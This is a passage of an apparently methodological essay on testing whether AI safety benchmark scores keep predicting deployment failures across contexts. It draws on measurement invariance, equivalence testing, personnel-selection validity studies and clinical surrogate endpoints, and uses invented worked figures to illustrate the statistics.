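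Reliability also depends on how much the models vary in θ. A reliability of 0.8 could come from a variance of 80 in θ and 20 in the error. If developers came to train their models in similar ways and the variance of θ fell to 20, reliability would fall to 0.5. Each extra point on the benchmark would then predict 5 fewer failures instead of 8, even though the test had not changed. Similarly, Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008) note in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* that a test may have a reliability of 0.95 in the general population but a much lower one among applicants to a single university, who have already sorted themselves by ability.

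### A fair test can fail and a biased one can pass

In this example, any two models with the same θ have the same distribution of benchmark scores, whichever generation they belong to. This property is called measurement invariance, written P(S | θ, group) = P(S | θ). Predictive invariance, P(Y | S, group) = P(Y | S), still fails.

Suppose that every newer model gains 2.5 points because some of the questions leaked into its training data. The average score of the newer group rises to 62.5, while its average disposition stays at 60. A newer model that scores 55 has an estimated θ of 60 + 0.8 × (55 − 62.5) = 54, the same as an older model with that score. The benchmark therefore passes the test of predictive invariance even though it is biased in favour of newer models.

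| Group | Mean of θ | Fair test: estimated θ at a score of 55 | Fair test: expected failures | Leaked test: estimated θ at a score of 55 | Leaked test: expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models | 50 | 54 | 460 | 54 | 460 |
| Newer models | 60 | 56 | 440 | 54 | 460 |

The psychometrician Roger Millsap showed in 1997 that this conflict is general in the common factor model, where scores depend on an unobserved trait plus error. As Borsboom and colleagues summarise his result, when groups differ on the trait, each kind of invariance implies a violation of the other, except in a few "esoteric situations". In the example, the fair test would also have passed if the two groups' means had been equal or the scores had contained no error.

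Borsboom and colleagues suspect that psychologists long confused the two properties because they treated the outcome as if it were the trait itself and wrongly assumed that if the regression of outcomes on scores is the same in two groups, the regression of scores on outcomes must be the same too.

An auditor who has only scores and failure rates would find the leaked benchmark stable and the fair one unstable. Millsap and Meredith (1992) concluded in *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias* that studies relying only on observed measures cannot, in general, diagnose measurement bias or its absence. The leaked benchmark is also stable only by coincidence, because the leak added exactly 2.5 points. If it had added 5 points, newer models that score 55 would have 480 expected failures, and the old forecast of 460 would be too low.

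### Which invariance should define bias

Psychologists have disagreed about which of the two properties makes a test unbiased. In 1968, T. Anne Cleary defined a test as unbiased if the regression of the outcome on the score is the same in every group. The 1999 edition of the American *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* endorsed that view. Borsboom and colleagues argue for measurement invariance instead.

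They mainly argue that a test can be unbiased by Cleary's definition even though equally able people from different ethnic groups have different expected scores. The leaked benchmark has the same defect, since equally safe models from different generations have different expected scores. Their other objection is that predictive invariance depends on which outcome a researcher measures and when, and that both choices are largely arbitrary.

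The verdict can also reverse depending on whether we regress failures on scores or scores on failures. Suppose that failure rates are as noisy an indicator of θ as scores are. With the fair benchmark, newer models fail less often than older ones with the same score, so the benchmark seems to underrate newer models. But among models with 450 failures, the newer ones have an average score of 56 and the older ones 54, so the same fair benchmark seems to overrate newer models. A definition based on θ avoids this contradiction because it specifies that dispositions cause scores.

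These are good reasons to define bias by measurement invariance, but weaker reasons for a forecaster to set predictive invariance aside. Someone who wants to know how many harmful answers a chatbot will give next year has already chosen an outcome and a date, so the choice is not arbitrary. A forecaster also needs the relation between score and outcome to hold, whether or not the benchmark is fair to every model.

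The statistician Howard Wainer, quoted by Borsboom and colleagues, distinguishes measurements from contests. In a measurement, such as a medical diagnosis, the examiner should use everything relevant, including the patient's group. In a contest, such as selection for a job, the employer should not prefer one of two applicants with equal scores because of their family background. An analyst forecasting failures is making a measurement and can fit a separate line for each generation of models. A rule that gives lighter duties to every model below a fixed score is closer to a contest between developers, who could reasonably object if identical scores led to different treatment.

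### One pass mark for two groups

Fixed thresholds create a related problem, which is the main subject of Borsboom and colleagues' paper. They call a procedure selection invariant if four rates are the same in every group: the share of suitable candidates who pass, the share of unsuitable candidates who fail, the share of passing candidates who are suitable, and the share of failing candidates who are unsuitable. They proved that a test with measurement invariance generally cannot be selection invariant when the groups differ on the trait.

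In the benchmark example, suppose a regulator approves every model that scores at least 55, and a model is suitable if its θ is at least 55. With normal distributions and the variances of 80 and 20 given above, about 24% of the older models that pass are unsuitable, compared with about 8% of the newer ones. Among the models that fail, about 24% of the newer ones are suitable, compared with about 8% of the older ones. These differences arise even with a fair benchmark and a common pass mark, because the two groups have different shares of models on each side of the threshold.

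Borsboom and colleagues simulated groups whose means were one standard deviation apart and selected the top 5% or 25% of candidates. The share of suitable candidates who passed differed between the groups by 5 to 10 percentage points. The share of passing candidates who were suitable differed by up to 20 points when the test was less reliable. The researchers recommend extra questions for candidates near the pass mark, where most of the mistakes occur. The same remedy would be easy to apply to a benchmark, since a model can answer more prompts within minutes.

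*Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2023) corrected part of the proof. Two of the inequalities for groups with unequal variances pointed the wrong way. The 2008 paper also set the threshold for suitability to zero, wrongly assuming that this lost no generality. The direction of some differences depends on how far each group's mean is from the threshold, in that group's standard deviations.

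The central conflict still holds after the correction, under weaker assumptions. Candidates with more of the trait must be more likely to pass, and the trait's distribution must belong to a broad family that includes the normal distribution. The conflict no longer requires normal distributions or a linear relation between trait and score. Heesen and Romeijn also compare it with a result about fairness in machine learning, published in 2017 by Kleinberg and colleagues and by Chouldechova. If two groups contain different shares of suitable people, a classifier that detects suitable and unsuitable people equally well in both groups will make more trustworthy predictions for one group than for the other.

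### Testing both kinds together

Millsap observed in 2007 that researchers rarely examined both kinds of invariance in the same data, although they could have. He later helped do this in *High-Stakes Testing Case Study* (Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues, 2019), which used data on students who entered 176 American colleges between 2006 and 2008. The data included scores on three parts of the SAT, a college admissions test, along with school grades and first-year college grades.

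Their model has two sets of equations, both of which can differ between groups. The first relates each part of the SAT to an unobserved ability, and the second relates college grades to the same ability. They substitute the critical reading score for the ability and use the other scores to correct for the resulting error. A group difference in the first set is evidence of measurement bias. A group difference in the second means that students in different groups get different grades even when they have equal ability, not just equal scores. In the notation used for benchmarks, this means that a or b has changed.

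The mathematics test showed clear signs of bias. Culpepper and colleagues rejected measurement invariance at the 1% level in 74.5% of the 247 comparisons of Black and White students and in 29.9% of the 264 comparisons of Hispanic and White students. On average, Black students scored about a third of a standard deviation lower in mathematics than White students with the same estimated ability. The writing test showed no significant difference in any comparison at the 1% level.

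They also revisited the usual finding that colleges would need different prediction lines for different groups. Using observed scores, the intercepts of those lines differed significantly at the 5% level in 153 of the comparisons between Black and White students. In 41 of the 153, the difference was no longer significant once the model allowed for measurement error. Measurement error did not necessarily cause the difference in those 41 cases, because a more complicated model also tends to give less precise estimates. The average gap shrank only from 0.19 to 0.17 grade points.

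A joint test could show whether a benchmark-based forecast failed because the score measured newer models differently or because dispositions had begun to produce different behaviour. The test would need several benchmarks that measure the same disposition, which may exist for some harms. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* found that five benchmarks ranked 13 models similarly for concrete categories such as fraud and adult content, but not for privacy, political campaigning or hate.

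To test the other benchmarks in the set, researchers must also assume that at least one treats all groups of models alike. Culpepper and colleagues assumed this about the critical reading test, but the assumption is harder to defend for language models. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that researchers cannot take measurement invariance between models for granted, because developers fine-tune models to different degrees and on different data.

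Benchmark studies also have less data. One of the 511 comparisons in the college study included 1,099 students, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 134 models in the largest analysis of its kind, and no deployment outcomes for any of them. They caution that their results do not show that the benchmarks predict safety in deployment. Without those outcomes, researchers can study how dispositions relate to scores, but not how dispositions relate to behaviour in deployment.

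## How to test a benchmark for invariance

A team that tests a benchmark for invariance needs deployment outcomes, but it needs one assumption fewer than researchers who look for causes. They have to assume that the environment does not act directly on the outcome, whereas the team tests whether the context affects the outcome once the score is known. The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the outcome Y, how to measure it, and which run of the benchmark supplies S.
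2. Choose contexts that differ in the respects that might matter, such as tools, instructions or hostile users.
3. Run the same models in every context, and include models with a wide range of scores.
4. Fit a regression of Y on S in each context.
5. Compare the intercepts, slopes and residual scatter, using margins written down in advance.
6. Leave out one context at a time, fit the relation on the others, and predict the outcomes in the context left out.

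### Decisions to make before collecting data

The definition of the outcome has to cover awkward cases such as refusals. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine automated tests of persuasion on the same fifteen language models. They scored refusals as zero, which describes the model as people would encounter it in use. Excluding refusals describes the model only when it attempts the task. Models that refused some tasks but not others lowered the agreement between the tests by about a quarter. If a team scored refusals as zero in one context and excluded them in another, its regression lines could differ for that reason alone.

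The scorer should also apply the same standard in every context. An AI judge that is stricter with long agent transcripts than with short chats would raise the measured failure rate of every agent, and the team would mistake this for an effect of the context. People can check for this by marking a sample from each context by hand.

Measuring rare failures takes a lot of data. A model that fails 10 times per 100,000 conversations on average will usually show between 4 and 16 failures in a sample of that size. A context with fewer recorded conversations will therefore have more residual scatter, even if benchmark scores track the true failure rate just as closely there.

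The scale of Y affects which kind of invariance failure the team finds. Suppose three models have 20, 40 and 80 failures per 100,000 conversations in one context, and 40, 80 and 160 in another. If the team analyses the raw rates, the slope doubles. If it analyses their logarithms, the slope stays the same and only the intercept changes. Logarithms suit rates that differ by large factors, but zero has no logarithm, so if some models had no failures, the team should use a method for counts, such as Poisson regression.

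Contexts are most informative when they differ in one respect at a time. If an email agent differs from consumer chat in its users, tools and instructions, any of these could explain a change in the relation between benchmark scores and deployment behaviour. Testing all four combinations of tools or no tools and ordinary or hostile users would separate the effects of tools and users. The team must not define contexts by the outcome. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* allows researchers to split a data set into environments by a variable that the outcome does not affect. Splitting by whether users complained would break this rule, because failures cause complaints.

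*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives advice for experiments with human participants that also applies to invariance tests. It warns that researchers have many hidden choices in model settings, prompts and analysis, and recommends that they specify the population, task, context and system they expect a finding to apply to.

### What each kind of failure means

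The comparison in step 5 can fail in several ways, and recalibration fixes some of these failures. Recalibrating means keeping the benchmark but re-estimating the line from outcomes in the new context.

| What changes | Effect on the old forecast | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept only | Wrong by the same amount at every score | Re-estimate the intercept |
| Slope | Error depends on the score | Re-estimate the intercept and slope |
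| Residual scatter only | Right on average, with the wrong margin for error | Re-estimate the margin, or add a predictor |
| Slope falls to zero | Sees differences between models that the new context does not bear out | Find another benchmark |

If only the intercept changes, the scores still predict the same ranking of models, and evaluators can estimate the size of the shift from the outcomes of a few models, even if their scores are similar. Re-estimating a slope requires models with different scores. If the slope is zero, recalibration gives every model the same forecast, so the scores don't help predict how the models' outcomes will differ.

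The intercept is the forecast for a model that scores zero, which may be far from any real model's score. Subtracting the pass mark from every score first is more useful, because the intercept then becomes the expected outcome for a model that just passes.

Medical researchers see the same failures when they use a formula for predicting illness in a new hospital. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) describes the Wells score, which doctors use to rule out blood clots in the deep veins. Among the hospital outpatients used to develop the score, 3% of the low-risk group had a clot, compared with 12% in primary care, partly because doctors there selected patients for testing differently.

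Such a formula can keep ranking patients well while its absolute forecasts go wrong. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* found this when testing a model of the lung disease in other periods and regions. Re-estimating the intercept generally improved the forecasts. Slopes sometimes vary too. *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* found that, across 19 centres of a clinical trial, the calibration intercepts had a standard deviation of 0.82, while the slopes had a mean of 0.96 and a standard deviation of 0.16.

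Recalibration requires observed outcomes from the new context, so it can't be done in time for a forecast before release. Adding a predictor takes even longer. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* treats this step as similar to developing a new model, which would need its own external validation.

### Why correlations should not be compared

A correlation can change while the underlying relation stays the same, as it did for rainfall and crop height. Researchers who compare benchmarks still often report correlations. For example, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, drawn from a set of 17, that had at least five models in common.

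In the examples from here on, higher values of both S and Y mean safer behaviour, so slopes are positive. For a slope b, the correlation is

r = b × SD(S) / √(b² × SD(S)² + residual variance),

where SD means standard deviation. Take a slope of 0.6 and a residual SD of 0.8. If S has an SD of 1, then r = 0.6/√(0.36 + 0.64) = 0.60. If S has an SD of 0.5, then r = 0.3/√(0.09 + 0.64) = 0.35. The correlation falls only because the scores vary less.

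Psychologists call this effect range restriction. It would arise if a consumer chatbot company considered every available model but a hospital considered only those with high scores. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) show it in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, which compares widely used benchmarks. Two benchmarks often agreed across a wide range of models but disagreed about the few at the top. The correlation between one pair ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the models included. Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least 10 models, preferably more, chosen at random from the whole range.

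Correlations can also be equal in two contexts when the relation between benchmark score and behaviour differs. If S has an SD of 1, a slope of 0.3 with a residual SD of 0.4 gives a correlation of 0.60. This is the same correlation as in the first example, but each extra point on the benchmark predicts half as much improvement. Correlation also doesn't depend on the intercept. In the invented figures for consumer chat and the email agent, the correlation is perfect in both contexts, although the lines differ.

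Standardising the data within each context does not help. Campbell (2020), in *Equivalence testing for standardized effect sizes in linear regression*, notes that with a single predictor the standardised slope equals the correlation. A team that wants convenient units should divide by the same fixed number in every context.

Selecting models by their scores does not by itself change an ordinary regression slope. The slope can change if models are selected by their outcomes, for instance if a team leaves out those that a developer withdrew after bad behaviour. It can also change if the models' dispositions become more alike, because the score then becomes less reliable. If a team runs the same models in every context and uses one laboratory score for each, neither the selection of models nor the reliability of the score differs between contexts.

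### What fifteen models can show

The standard error of a slope, which measures its uncertainty, is

residual SD / (SD(S) × √(n − 1)),

where n is the number of models. With 15 models, a residual SD of 0.5 and an SD of 1 for S, it is 0.5/√14, or 0.134. For the difference between slopes from two separate groups of 15, it is √2 times larger, or 0.189. The 95% interval extends about 2.06 standard errors either way, which is ±0.39.

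Suppose the estimated slopes in two contexts are 0.6 and 0.3, and the interval for their difference runs from −0.09 to 0.69. The interval includes zero, so the usual test finds no significant difference, even though the second estimated slope is half the first. If these were the true slopes, the test would detect the difference only about one time in three.

A change in residual scatter is also hard to detect. With 15 models in each context, the residual SD in one context would have to be nearly 1.8 times that in the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Correlations are also imprecise. Dementaviciute and colleagues put the standard error of a rank correlation between 15 models at about 0.27 when the true value is near zero, so 15 models are enough to distinguish strong agreement from little or none. By the same formula, the standard error would be 0.5 with five models.

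### Equivalence tests

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call reporting non-significant results as "no difference" one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science. They recommend an equivalence test, in which testers start by assuming that the contexts differ by at least some margin Δ, instead of assuming no difference, and then look for evidence against this.

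The usual version consists of two one-sided tests. The first tests the hypothesis that the difference is Δ or more, and the second that it is −Δ or less. If the team rejects both at the 5% level, it can conclude that the difference lies between −Δ and Δ. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that range. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side. *Multiple testing* (2026) explains that running two tests here does not require a stricter significance level, because the two hypotheses cannot both be true.

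With a margin of 0.2, two groups of 15 models could hardly ever pass. The 90% interval would extend about 0.32 either way, too wide even if the two estimated slopes were identical. If the true slopes are equal, the number of models needed in each context for an 80% chance of passing is approximately

n = 1 + 2 × residual variance × (1.645 + 1.282)² / (Δ² × variance of S).

The 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level, and the 1.282 from the 80% chance of success, which leaves a 10% chance of failure on each side. With a residual SD of 0.5, an SD of 1 for S and Δ = 0.2, this gives about 108 models in each context, provided their errors are independent. If the SD of S were 0.5, the team would need about 430, because a narrow range of scores makes the slope much harder to estimate, though it does not bias the estimate. If the true slopes differed by 0.1, which is within the margin, the team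 would need about 310 models even with an SD of 1 for S.

With very large samples, a difference can be both statistically significant and small enough to ignore. Suppose a team had 1,000 models in each context and estimated slopes of 0.6 and 0.5. The 95% interval for the difference would run from about 0.06 to 0.14, which excludes zero but lies well within a margin of ±0.2.

### Choosing the margin

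The margin should depend on the decision that the forecast will be used for. If two lines cross at the average score and their slopes differ by 0.2, their forecasts differ by 0.4 for a model two SDs from the average. If an error of 0.4 could lead a buyer to approve an unsafe model, a margin of 0.2 for the slopes is too wide. A team can also apply the margin to the difference between the two forecasts at the pass mark, where an error is most likely to change a decision.

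Tomek and colleagues explain that drug regulators use a fixed convention, counting two versions of a drug as equivalent when the 90% interval for the ratio of their average measurements lies between 0.80 and 1.25. A similar limit on the ratio of failure rates would be easy to understand, but it would treat a 25% increase in rude answers the same as a 25% increase in answers that help someone plan a suicide, which matters more. Researchers have already used equivalence margins to compare scaffolds.

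Campbell warns against calculating the margin from the observed data, for example by setting it at half the standard deviation in the sample. The hypothesis would then depend on chance features of the sample, and the test's error rate could be higher than its stated rate. Campbell also notes that a finding of equivalence is meaningless if the margin is too wide and hard to obtain if it is too narrow.

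A regulator may care only about forecasts that are too optimistic. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a one-sided version of the test for this purpose. In the example above, it would reduce the requirement from 108 models per context to about 78. The regulator would have to choose this version before seeing the results, and would not learn whether the benchmark was keeping safe models off the market.

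### Running the same models in both contexts

A team can compare the slopes in two contexts much more precisely by testing the same models in both. A model that behaves worse in chat than its score suggests will often do so as an email agent too, because the benchmark missed the same weakness both times. If each model has a single laboratory score, S, the team can subtract each model's outcome in one context from its outcome in the other and regress the difference on S. The resulting slope is the difference between the slopes for the two contexts, and errors common to both contexts cancel.

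If the residuals in the two contexts have correlation c, the variance of the slope difference is multiplied by 1 − c. The table again uses a residual SD of 0.5 and an SD of 1 for S. Its last column gives the number of models required according to the formula above, which underestimates by one or two models when samples are small.

| Design | 95% interval for the slope difference with 15 models per context | Models per context to show equivalence within ±0.2 |
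|---|---|---|
| Different models in each context | ±0.39 | 108 |
| Same models, c = 0.5 | ±0.29 | 55 |
| Same models, c = 0.8 | ±0.18 | 23 |

With c = 0.8, slopes of 0.6 and 0.3 would differ significantly even with 15 models. The gain depends on c, which the team can estimate only after measuring outcomes in both contexts. If the team reruns the benchmark in each context, every model has two scores, and subtraction no longer isolates the slope difference. The team then needs a regression with a separate term for each model.

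### Models from the same family

Models from the same developer often share training data and methods, so fifteen models may provide much less information than fifteen independent ones. For families of equal size m, ignoring this understates the variance of a slope by a factor of roughly

1 + (m − 1) × (correlation of scores within families) × (correlation of residuals within families).

With five families of three models and both correlations at 0.5, the factor is 1.5, so the 95% interval in the first row of the table should be about ±0.48 instead of ±0.39. With families of six and the same correlations, the factor is 2.25, and the number of models needed per context rises from 108 to about 243. If models in the same family were identical, fifteen models from five families would count as five.

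Subtracting outcomes removes a model family's effect only if that effect is the same in both contexts. If one developer trained its models to resist planted instructions, those models may all do better than their scores suggest as email agents, but not in chat. A team can allow for such effects by resampling whole families instead of single models when it calculates uncertainty.

Another check is to predict one model family's results using data from the other families. Gevers and Daelemans (2026) did this in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* with 23 models from six families, using common-sense benchmarks to predict accuracy on eight tasks that require similar reasoning. On one task, recognising that someone holds a false belief, predictions that used these benchmarks explained up to 48% of the variance in the accuracy of unseen families. Predictions from model size and other tests did worse than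 guessing the average. For sarcasm, predictions were still worse than guessing the average after the common-sense benchmarks were added. The study predicted results on other tests, not behaviour in deployment, and Gevers and Daelemans treat the results as descriptive because they had only six families.

A team can also split models by date, which is closer to how developers use forecasts. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted the benchmark scores of 27 models using only data from before each model's release. With five known scores for the new model, the median error was 4.83 points. The study also found that scores are easier to predict when the data include similar models, so a new version of a familiar model is an easier test than a new developer's first model.

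### When there are many comparisons

Five contexts form ten pairs, so comparing the intercept, slope and scatter in each pair requires 30 tests. If the relation were the same everywhere and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 79%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, giving 0.17% here.

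This correction reduces false positives, but it also makes real differences harder to detect. A team that treats the absence of significant differences as proof of invariance could therefore make its benchmark look more invariant by adding tests.

Equivalence tests do not have this problem if the team claims invariance only when every comparison passes. A false claim would then require at least one test to pass despite a true difference, and each test already limits that risk to 5%. However, requiring every comparison to pass lowers the chance of success. If a team compared four contexts with a fifth, and each test were independent with an 80% chance of passing, all four would pass only 41% of the time. If the team instead reported only the comparisons that passed, it would need to correct for multiple comparisons.

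Gevers and Daelemans used a milder correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the significant results. Once they controlled for model size, family and performance on other tests, none of their correlations remained significant. They point out that the analysis had little power because it used many controls and few models, so the benchmarks may still carry information that the controls don't.

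### Whether the context still helps to predict the outcome

Invariance means that anyone who knows a model's score learns nothing more about its outcome from knowing the context. A team can test this with a single regression on the data from two contexts:

Y = a + bS + cE + d(E × S) + noise,

where E is 0 in the first context and 1 in the second. The coefficient c is the difference in intercepts, and d is the difference in slopes. If both are zero, the expected outcome at each score is the same in both contexts. The team still has to compare the scatter separately.

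*Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen, 2017) describes more flexible versions of the test for nonlinear relations. One trains two models to predict Y, the first from S alone and the second from S and the context, and compares their accuracy on new data. Another predicts the context, first from S alone and then from S and Y. If the relation is invariant, the added variable should not improve the prediction in either test.

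These methods help because fitting straight lines to a curved relation can suggest a difference between contexts where none exists. Suppose Y = S² in both contexts, but scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the first and between 1 and 2 in the second. The best-fitting lines have slopes of 1 and 3, although the relation is the same. Benchmarks can produce such curves when many models score close to 100%, since models with the same near-perfect score may still behave quite differently in use. If scores differ between contexts, a team should at least repeat the comparison over the range of scores that the contexts share.

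Even flexible methods assume that the relation is simple in some way. Heinze-Deml and colleagues cite a proof that no useful test of this kind can control its false-alarm rate without assumptions about the data. Flexible methods also generally need more data. With 15 or 20 models, a team will usually have to settle for a straight line or a simple curve and check by eye whether it fits.

### Predicting a context left out

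The last step imitates how a developer uses a benchmark in practice, forecasting outcomes in a new context from how scores related to outcomes in earlier ones. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* includes a formal test for this. The team fits the line without one context, forecasts the outcomes there, and compares the squared errors with the scatter in the other contexts, allowing for uncertainty in the line. It repeats this for each context and applies a Bonferroni correction.

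Even this test can miss a large change. Suppose a team has three contexts with 15 different models in each, and the slope is 0.6 in two of them and 0.3 in the third. With a residual SD of 0.5, the average squared error in the third context rises from 0.25 to about 0.34, or 1.4 times the expected value. The ratio would have to reach about 2.0 to be significant at the 5% level, before any correction.

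The team should therefore report the errors themselves as well as the test result. It can also regress the actual outcomes on the forecasts, as Riley and colleagues recommend for medical formulas. The slope should be 1. A slope below 1 means the forecasts were too extreme, so models with high scores did worse than predicted and models with low scores did better.

Leaving out a whole context is a harder test than leaving out random data points. Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, note that when researchers split a large data set at random, the two parts differ only by chance. Heinze-Deml and colleagues left out one continent at a time when predicting changes in countries' fertility rates between 1973 and 2008. Their method's 80% intervals contained the true change for 88% of countries,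 compared with 61% for a standard machine-learning method that used all the predictors, whether or not they were causes.

Good average results can conceal large errors in particular contexts. Riley and colleagues describe a formula for diagnosing blood clots that researchers checked in 12 studies with 10,014 patients. Overall, the formula predicted 1.02 times as many cases as doctors found, which is almost perfect. But the results varied so much between studies that in a new population the formula could plausibly predict anywhere from 0.38 to 2.72 times the actual number of cases (the 95% prediction interval).

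The number of contexts limits how well a team can estimate variation between them. Suppose the intercept varies between contexts according to a normal distribution, and the team measures it precisely in each one. With three contexts, the 95% prediction interval for a new context extends about 5 times the observed standard deviation on either side of the mean; with twelve, about 2.3 times. Testing more models in the same three contexts would not narrow the interval. For the same reason, statisticians who combine clinical trials use two-level models that treat both patients and trials as samples.

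## What personnel testing and clinical trials found

Psychologists who study hiring tests and statisticians who design clinical trials have worked for decades on the question that benchmark developers now face. Employers want to know whether a test that predicted job performance in one company will predict it in another. Drug regulators want to know whether an early measurement, such as tumour growth, will predict survival for a new drug as well as it did for earlier ones. Both fields have far more data on outcomes than benchmark developers do.

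### One test in many workplaces

In personnel psychology, the validity of a test usually means the correlation between people's scores and their job performance, often as rated by a supervisor. For more than 50 years, most personnel psychologists believed in situational specificity, the view that a test's validity depends on the details of each workplace. They believed this because the same kind of test, used for apparently the same job, had produced very different correlations in different companies. They therefore advised each employer to run its own study before relying on a test.

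Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued in 1977 that chance and flaws in the studies could explain most of these differences. If the true correlation is ρ in every workplace and each study includes N workers, the observed correlations will still vary, with a variance of about

(1 − ρ²)² / (N − 1).

*Refinements in Validity Generalization Methods* (Schmidt, Law and colleagues, 1993) puts the average observed correlation in such studies at about 0.20. One of its data sets contains 57 studies of mental ability tests for clerical workers, with about 65 workers per study. Even if a test worked equally well everywhere, 95% of studies with that average correlation and sample size would report a correlation between −0.04 and 0.44. Only about one in three would find a statistically significant correlation, so many employers would wrongly conclude that the test did not work for them.

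Validity generalization is the claim that a test's validity carries over to new workplaces. To test it, researchers calculate how much a test's measured validity would vary between studies because of sampling error and other artefacts, and compare this with the observed variance. Artefacts are differences between studies that are unrelated to how well the test works, such as unreliable supervisor ratings or range restriction.

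Schmidt and colleagues estimated how much of the variance within 32 sets of correlations from clerical jobs was due to artefacts, using studies from the 1920s to the 1970s. With the original method, the average was 70%. After they refined the calculation and removed some less precise correlations, it rose to 82%, or 87% for five classic abilities such as verbal and quantitative ability. Their estimate of the standard deviation of true validity between workplaces fell from 0.150 to 0.106.

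Situational specificity also implies that repeated studies in the same workplace should agree. In two earlier projects, Schmidt, Hunter and their co-workers found that such studies disagreed about as much as studies from different workplaces. This is strong evidence that psychologists had mistaken a lot of noise for real differences between workplaces.

Schmidt and colleagues suggested that the true variation might be close to zero, since some of what remained could come from artefacts they could not correct for, such as data-entry errors. But the percentages make the remaining variation look less important than it is. When studies are small, sampling error can account for most of the variance even if workplaces differ enough to matter. An SD of 0.106 would put a tenth of workplaces at least 0.14 below the average validity, and another tenth at least 0.14 above it. As in tests of benchmarks,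 data consistent with zero variation don't show that the variation is negligible.

### Lower averages and a wide spread

In 1998, Schmidt and Hunter published an influential summary of the average validity of common selection methods. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded that psychologists had considerably overestimated validity, mainly because earlier researchers had corrected too much for range restriction. About 80% of the studies tested current employees, whom companies had hired by other means (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*). These employees' scores probably varied almost as much as applicants' scores, but researchers had applied a large correction derived from applicants whom companies had selected with the test.

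The table compares the old and new averages. The last column gives the range that should contain the true validity in 80% of settings, based on the reported SDs.

| Selection method | 1998 average | 2022 average | Middle 80% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Biographical questionnaire | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 to 0.50 |
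| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.40 |

The 1998 summary reported only averages. Sackett and colleagues argue that the validity of structured interviews should be read as ".42, plus or minus .24". At the bottom of that range, interview ratings explain about 3% of the variance in job performance, and at the top about 44%. An employer who wants to avoid a bad result might prefer a biographical questionnaire, which has a slightly lower average validity but a better lower limit.

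Sackett and colleagues suggest several reasons for the spread. Researchers may use one name for different tests, and some employers design their tests carelessly. Supervisors may also rate different things, and jobs differ in what they require. Only the differences in job requirements are workplace effects of the kind that situational specificity refers to. The others are differences in how people measure the score or the outcome. Some of the spread may also come from uneven range restriction.

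The relation may also have changed over time. A newer analysis of 113 studies from this century found that cognitive ability tests had an average validity of only 0.23. The researchers suspect that fewer people now work in manufacturing and more work in teams, so supervisors also rate cooperation, which depends less on cognitive ability. If so, the tests may predict technical work as well as they ever did, but "job performance" now includes more than that.

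Other psychologists dispute the revision, and some maintain that range restriction is just as severe among current employees. In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues point to two datasets from the same US government test battery, each covering about 38,000 people. From the older set, Hunter had estimated that applicants' scores were about 50% more spread out than employees' scores. The same method gave only 6% for the newer set, after an adjustment for pooling different jobs. Sackett and colleagues recommend using the published averages to identify promising tests, not to estimate their validity in any particular workplace.

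### Prentice's criterion

A surrogate endpoint is a quickly measured result that medical researchers use in place of the outcome that matters to patients. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate is valid if a test for a treatment effect on the surrogate is also a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, list four conditions for checking this, where S is the surrogate and Y the true outcome:

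1. The treatment affects S.
2. The treatment affects Y.
3. S helps to predict Y.
4. For patients with the same S, knowing which treatment they received does not help to predict Y.

The fourth condition is the central one. It can be written

P(Y | S, treatment) = P(Y | S),

which is predictive invariance with the treatment groups as environments. If it holds, a treatment that leaves the distribution of S unchanged must also leave the distribution of Y unchanged.

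The conditions are hard to apply. In two large trials for advanced ovarian cancer, the time until the disease progressed correlated at 0.94 with survival time, after allowing for treatment. The surrogate still failed the second condition, because the treatment's effect on survival was not quite significant (p = 0.079). Such failures will be common, because researchers mostly want a surrogate when they have no clear result for the true outcome. A trial can also seem to meet the fourth condition merely because it is too small.

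Laurence Freedman and colleagues suggested estimating the proportion of the treatment effect that the surrogate explains. In the ovarian cancer trials, where the surrogate was progression, this estimate was 134%, which is impossible for a true proportion. It exceeded 100% because the estimated effect on survival changed direction once the researchers adjusted for progression.

### Association between patients and between trials

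Buyse and colleagues replaced the four conditions with a method that uses many trials and distinguishes two kinds of association. It has four steps:

1. Measure how closely S and Y are associated among patients, after accounting for treatment. This is individual-level surrogacy.
2. In each trial, estimate the treatment's effect on S, called α, and its effect on Y, called β.
3. Regress β on α across the trials. The share of the variance in β that the regression explains is the trial-level R².
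4. Use the regression to predict β in a new trial where researchers have measured only α.

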